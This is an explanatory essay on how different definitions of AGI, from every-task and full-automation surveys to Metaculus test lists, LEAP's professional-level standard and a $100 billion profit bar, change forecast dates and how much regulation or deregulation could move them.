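Forrester, a consultancy, says that sceptics keep raising the standard for AGI. It considers Astra to be AGI, but "just barely competent", and thinks Marcus's ten tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. The screenplay task supports this complaint. Musser also describes a long period when AI researchers changed their account of what separates people from machines after every advance, from chess to chatbots.

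But Forrester's own standard for AGI is low. Its first stage is software that acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which leaves out most of what "general" was supposed to mean. Forrester is also selling a report that it says predicted this stage in August 2025. Its strongest point is that it published its criteria a year before Astra, so it can't have designed them to fit the model.

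Marcus thinks the standard for AGI is being lowered, pointing to the move from flexible intelligence to valuable work, and then to profit. The jasmi.news history finds a similar shift over several decades toward definitions that are easier to measure and achieve. It cites one of Altman's later descriptions of AGI, a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". That is a much narrower range than Gubrud's "essentially any phase of operations".

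Both sides are partly right, because researchers have made the tests harder while several companies and investors have made the definition easier to meet. Replacing a test that a machine has passed doesn't necessarily make the definition more demanding. Legg and Hutter compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence of numbers can follow a hidden pattern and still pass every available test of randomness. When somebody finds the pattern, mathematicians look for a better test and keep the same definition of randomness. By the same reasoning, rejecting the Turing test after Eugene Goostman was legitimate, because the chatbot clearly lacked the general ability that the test was meant to detect. Requiring an Oscar-calibre screenplay from a system that was supposed to match an ordinary educated adult is different, because it changes the ability required.

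### Whether to abandon the term

Some people would rather stop using the term "AGI". Todd says it would ideally be replaced by more precise terms, such as AI that can automate coding, automate AI research or do most remote work at the cost of a skilled person. Researchers could test each separately, and each matters for a different reason. Automating AI research could speed up progress before AI can do most other jobs, while automating remote work would bring in revenue to pay for more compute. A government deciding whether to regulate AI could learn more from these milestones than from an argument about whether Astra counts as AGI.

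Aguilera Briones gives a deeper reason to doubt that more evidence will settle the matter. People use "intelligence" partly to describe a system and partly to express how much they value what it can do. Two researchers could agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because one values performance and the other values learning. He wants any institution that adopts a definition to state who wrote it, who profits from it, who checks whether a system meets it and who can change it. He doesn't propose a new definition himself. The $100 billion profit test would do badly on most of those four points, since two companies with money at stake wrote it in a private contract.

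Marcus replies that the core meaning has long been reasonably clear. In May 2023 he defined AGI as any flexible and general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" are "comparable to (or beyond)" those of people. Goertzel and Legg approved, as did Peter Voss, who may have coined the term independently. Gubrud's 1997 definition fits this reasonably well, as does the one that Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, published in 2025. On this view, companies have been changing the meaning of an established term.

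The history supports Marcus on breadth, since most researchers who set out to define AGI meant a machine that can handle roughly the range of problems that people can. That definition rules out the iPhone, Deep Blue and a company that is worth $1 billion for a day. The concept is also worth keeping because a machine with that range, unlike a tool for particular tasks, could replace workers in jobs that nobody had designed it for.

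The common core leaves open how reliable the machine has to be, which people it has to match, and whether one serious weakness disqualifies it. Marcus's word "comparable" doesn't settle any of these points, and the disagreement about Astra is mostly about them.

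## How the choice of definition changes the date and the effect of deregulation

Two forecasters can agree about how fast AI is improving and still give dates for AGI twenty years apart if one defines it as a machine that matches an average worker and the other as a machine that beats the best. Small changes in the wording of a question can also move the answer by decades. The definition also determines which laws could delay AGI, because some definitions only require that a system exists, while others require that people can buy it or that it has taken over their jobs.

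### Every task or every job

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. In October 2023 it asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They define full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

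Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. But FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or at most shortly afterwards, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task (HLMI) should also beat them at every occupation (FAOL). Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls "every task" a very high bar, since it includes physical as well as intellectual work.

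Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but the two questions differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date.

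Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption should not have affected either answer. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain part of the gap if respondents had read the question that way.

The gap also depends on which probability one quotes. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of only ten years.

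The form of the HLMI question also affects the forecast date. Half the respondents named the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2040 for respondents who named years and in 2057 for those who gave probabilities. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random and both used the same definition, so the 17-year gap comes from the form of the question.

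The curves also matter for FAOL. The 50% date of 2116 was 93 years away, but the respondents who gave probabilities were usually not asked about anything more than 50 years ahead, so their part of the estimate beyond that point is an extrapolation.

Both dates were earlier in the next survey, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the dates. Researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

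| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later. Depending on the definition used, a journalist could have reported that researchers had become slightly more optimistic about AI or much more pessimistic.

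Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 responded. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from frontier developers, which have been publishing less at the venues AI Impacts used to find respondents. The answers also predate every model released in 2025 and 2026.

### Passing a list of tests

Metaculus lists tests that a single system must pass, rather than using words like "every task". For "weakly general AI", the system has to pass a typed Turing test, score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reading, do as well in SAT mathematics as the top quarter of students, and learn to explore the first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play.

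The question about the "first general AI system" has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio and uses judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average 90% on the MMLU knowledge test with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

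In late July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one, so here the harder definition does have the later date. This four-year gap is better evidence of how much time a harder definition adds than the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the two Metaculus lists clearly require different abilities.

Neither list tests whether a system can hold a job. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting platform has to choose verifiable criteria, which narrows the target and probably makes its dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The criteria could also make the dates later, because a system may have all the required abilities before anyone organises a two-hour Turing test or gives it a model car to build.

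### Professional-level AI on sale

The Forecasting Research Institute chose a work-based definition of AGI for its expert panel, LEAP. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

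The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

News reports can easily leave out the "if". Someone who holds both of the median expert's views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to be 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The date with an even chance is therefore about 2057, seven years later than the headline date.

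The cost limit can also delay the date. Suppose the first system with the required skills costs 50 times as much as a professional, and the cost of running it falls to a third each year. It would take

$$\frac{\ln(50/5)}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

to become cheap enough, even if its skills never changed.

Even so, LEAP's definition looks easier to meet than HLMI's, because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. LEAP's experts also answered more than a year later, after much better models had come out, yet the date they gave is eight years after the one for HLMI. The requirement that the system be on sale could explain some of the gap, but the two surveys also asked different people in different ways, so subtracting one date from the other doesn't measure the effect of the definition.

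A footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. A reader who relies on the footnote will think the experts were forecasting something more demanding than the 90th percentile.

### Lower bars

Some forecasts of AI's performance at work have much earlier dates. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trends continue, AI will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030.

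That is twenty years before LEAP's median date, but success in the study means work of "minimally sufficient quality", and the study covers only tasks that a language model could attempt. A system could complete all of them acceptably and still do worse than most professionals at a whole job.

In October 2026, the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers using another fairly low bar: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said such AI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 5.9% said superintelligence exists. The sample is small (22.3% is 23 people), but the same group gave both answers in the same week.

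### How a new definition can look like a new forecast

The results from Mertens and colleagues can show how much depends on the required success rate. A success rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 70% means about 2.33 to 1. If the odds keep growing as they did between those two measurements, they rise 1.42-fold a year. The number of years from the third quarter of 2025 until AI reaches a given success rate is then

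$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{required odds} / 2.33)}{\ln 1.42}$$

For 90% success the required odds are 9 to 1, which gives 3.9 years, or mid-2029. For 99% success they are 99 to 1, which gives 10.7 years, or spring 2036. Two data points are too few for a serious forecast, but the calculation shows how much the required success rate changes the date.

Suppose a forecaster counts 90% success as good enough and predicts AGI in 2029. A few months later, an AI system makes an expensive mistake at a bank, so the forecaster decides that AGI should be right 99% of the time and moves the date to 2036. Newspapers report that AGI has slipped by seven years, although AI has improved exactly as expected. If Congress passed an AI law during those months, its opponents could blame the law for the delay. Supporters of deregulation could likewise credit a repeal for bringing AGI closer if the forecaster had instead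 lowered the required success rate.

A reader can guard against this by checking a few things about any timeline:

- **The task.** Does the system have to do some tasks, most tasks or all of them? Do they include physical work?
- **The standard.** Which people does the system have to match, how reliably, and at what cost?
- **The stage.** Does the system only have to exist, or does it have to be on sale or in wide use?
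- **The probability.** Is the date the one with a 50% chance or a 10% chance, and does it assume that something else happens first?
- **The judge.** Who decides that AGI has arrived, and can anyone check the decision?
- **The comparison.** If the date has moved, did the earlier forecast use the same definition, wording and method?

Percentages should be read as carefully as dates. For example, the 23% for rapid progress by 2030 in LEAP's first report is an expected share of panelists, not a probability, according to the corrected wording recorded in *Introducing LEAP*.

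Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) shows why the checks are useful. It reports that the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* now expect AGI between 2029 and 2032, and it calls these new dates "likely" without giving a probability. It describes AGI as AI that surpasses human cognitive performance "across a meaningful range of tasks", without saying which tasks or which people. Some existing systems arguably meet that description.

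The later date follows from the forecasters' estimate that AI had progressed at about two-thirds of the pace in their scenario. At that pace, the progress the scenario placed between the start of 2025 and the end of 2027 would take four and a half years instead of three, which puts AGI in mid-2029.

The comparison is harder because the sources use different baselines. Observer measures the change from the original 2025 scenario, so AGI appears to be moving away. But in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the same forecasters, moved his forecast for Automated Coder, the milestone for automated programming, to an earlier date. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter again. Both descriptions can be correct, because timelines can be longer than in the 2025 scenario but shorter than in more recent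 forecasts.

Past forecasts give another reason for caution. Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though the data are limited. Researchers' last two HLMI dates were 24 and 18 years away at the time, but their 2016 date was 45 years away, so this tendency can't explain the whole series.

### Disagreement that a shared definition does not remove

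Sarma and colleagues find that forecasters would disagree even if they used the same definition. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive.

LEAP's 2025 survey asked experts for the probability that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. It is much easier to agree on whether such a problem has been solved than on whether a machine is generally intelligent. Yet a quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

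The dispute over Automated Coder is similar, although its definition is fairly clear. The forecasters first tried to predict it from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. But Lifland and colleagues say that nobody knows what length would be enough and people strongly disagree about whether the trend will speed up. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate that gain. If AI makes engineers 50% faster today and the gain doubles every six months, it would reach 800% in two years, making them nine times as fast. Someone who thinks the gain doubles once a year would expect this to take four years.

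Experience with AI probably also affects forecasts. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with the staff of Anthropic, which published the survey. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. Among people who use AI at work, 26% of the adults and 59% of the staff say it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less. Anthropic's staff may be right because they know the technology better, or they may be generalising from programming, where AI is unusually useful. They also have a financial interest in its success.

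In the same survey, only 5% of American workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own job by 2030. Far more Americans expect AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, perhaps because a single discovery requires less breadth than an ordinary job.

A shared definition would still be useful. It would show which disagreements are about the technology and which are only about words.

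### Which rules matter under which definition

Sarma and colleagues note that legal limits can keep a system off the market for some time after its developer has built it. Such limits therefore delay AGI under only some definitions. The table compares five definitions and covers only direct effects.

| Bar for AGI | Rules on inputs, such as chips, power and visas | Rules on release, such as licences and suspensions | Rules on workplaces and professions |
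|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score | Can delay it | Almost no effect, since testers can use an unreleased model | No effect |
| Automated AI research | Can delay it | Almost no effect, unless they also restrict use inside the company | No effect |
| Commercially available professional-level AI | Can delay it | Can delay it until customers can buy the model | Little effect, since the AI only has to be able to do the work |
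| $100 billion in profit | Can delay it by raising costs | Can delay it by postponing sales | Can delay it by excluding customers |
| All labour automated in practice | Can delay it | Can delay it | Can prevent it for as long as they last |

**Benchmarks and automated research.** A developer can meet either of the first two definitions without selling anything. If a government banned all public releases, the company could keep training models, and its engineers could keep using the newest one. The ban would slow them down only later, if lost revenue led the company to buy fewer chips. In the earlier examples, even permanently losing the European market delayed progress by only about a month.

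The Fable 5 directive also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and a longer version of it could delay automated research. The audits in Lori Trahan's planned version of the FRONTIER Act could also delay it if Congress adopted them. Repealing the current release rules would have little effect.

Release rules matter much more under LEAP's definition, which requires professional-level AI to be on sale. Even a very capable model doesn't count if nobody can buy it. A one-year ban on selling the leading American model might still delay AGI by less than a year. If a Chinese developer stayed five months behind and sold an equally good model, the delay would be about five months. A ban in Europe alone would cause no direct delay, since the model would still be on sale elsewhere.

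Rules on who may practise a profession have little effect here. A state can forbid an AI system to practise law without making it worse at legal work. But such a rule could make it harder for LEAP's panelists, who decide whether AGI has arrived, to see how well the system performs in real cases.

**Profit.** Almost any rule that costs a developer money or customers can delay a profit threshold. Suppose a developer makes $12.5 billion a year and its profit doubles every year. It reaches $100 billion in three years. If rules on the use of AI in hospitals, banks and schools reduce its profit by a fifth, it starts from $10 billion and needs

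$$\log_2\left(\frac{100}{10}\right) \approx 3.32 \text{ years}$$

or about four months more. Removing those rules would bring AGI, defined in this way, four months closer without making any model more capable.

Deregulation can also reduce the leading company's profit. A licensing system that keeps new companies out protects existing developers. If a government abolished it, more competitors could enter and push down prices, and the leading company might take longer to earn $100 billion even as AI improved faster.

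**All labour automated.** The last bar differs from the survey's FAOL, which asks only whether someone could build the machines. If AGI means that machines actually do every job, the date depends on the last job to change hands:

$$T = \max_i \,(F_i + L_i)$$

For each occupation $i$, $F_i$ is the year when machines could do the job and $L_i$ is the number of years by which the law delays their use. Suppose machines could drive trucks in 2035 and perform surgery in 2045, but the law delays their use by 5 years in trucking and 15 years in surgery. Trucking is then automated in 2040 and surgery in 2060, so full automation arrives in 2060. Repealing the trucking rule would automate trucking five years sooner without changing the date of full automation, while repealing the surgery rule would bring that date forward by 15 years.

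Illinois, for example, has barred AI systems from providing psychotherapy since August 2025, though licensed therapists may use them for tasks such as paperwork. If Illinois kept that ban forever, machines would never do every job there, no matter how capable they became.

The case for deregulation is therefore strongest when AGI means AI that has taken over work throughout the economy. It is much weaker when AGI means the first system with the necessary abilities, because professional rules barely affect when that system arrives. Opponents of deregulation would be wrong to conclude that a rule has no effect on AGI, however AGI is defined, just because the rule hasn't slowed frontier research.

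### Months from regulation, decades from definitions

When AGI is defined by capability, most estimates of how much regulation changes its date are small. Current AI laws delay AGI by days or weeks. Looser rules on electricity and chips might bring it about two months sooner if it is already near. The AI Futures Project thinks that strict rules in the United States alone could delay it by at most a year or so. The Metaculus forecast on voluntary restraint by AI labs showed a difference of 25 months, though some of that may have had other causes. Only an international agreement or a lasting ban would plausibly delay AGI by many years.

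Definitions produce larger differences. The harder Metaculus test adds four years, and raising the success rate from 90% to 99% adds nearly seven in the example above. In the AI Impacts survey, the form of the question changed the HLMI date by 17 years, and asking about tasks rather than occupations changed the date by 56 to 104 years. Both survey differences exaggerate what a stricter definition would add, because the 17-year difference came from questions with identical definitions and the larger one came from questions that should have had nearly the same answer.

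A small change in the date of AGI caused by regulation can matter more than a large change caused by a new definition. A law that delays a system by two months gives people two more months to prepare for it if it is dangerous, or makes them wait two more months if it is useful. A stricter definition may move the date of AGI by twenty years, but the same systems still appear on the same days.

The definition changes how much time a faster pace can save, because a permanent 10% increase in pace saves one eleventh of the remaining wait. The table shows the time saved for the forecasts above, counting the wait from December 2026.

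| Bar | Forecast | Time saved by a 10% faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | 2 months |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | 6 months |
| HLMI, 2024 survey | 2042 | 1.4 years |
| LEAP's AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2.1 years |
| FAOL, 2024 survey | 2098 | 6.5 years |

The figures in the lower rows hold only if deregulation keeps progress 10% faster for decades. A single repeal is unlikely to do that, because other limits would then slow progress and later governments could restore the rule. A one-time 25% increase in chips would still bring AGI only about a month closer under every capability-based definition in the table.
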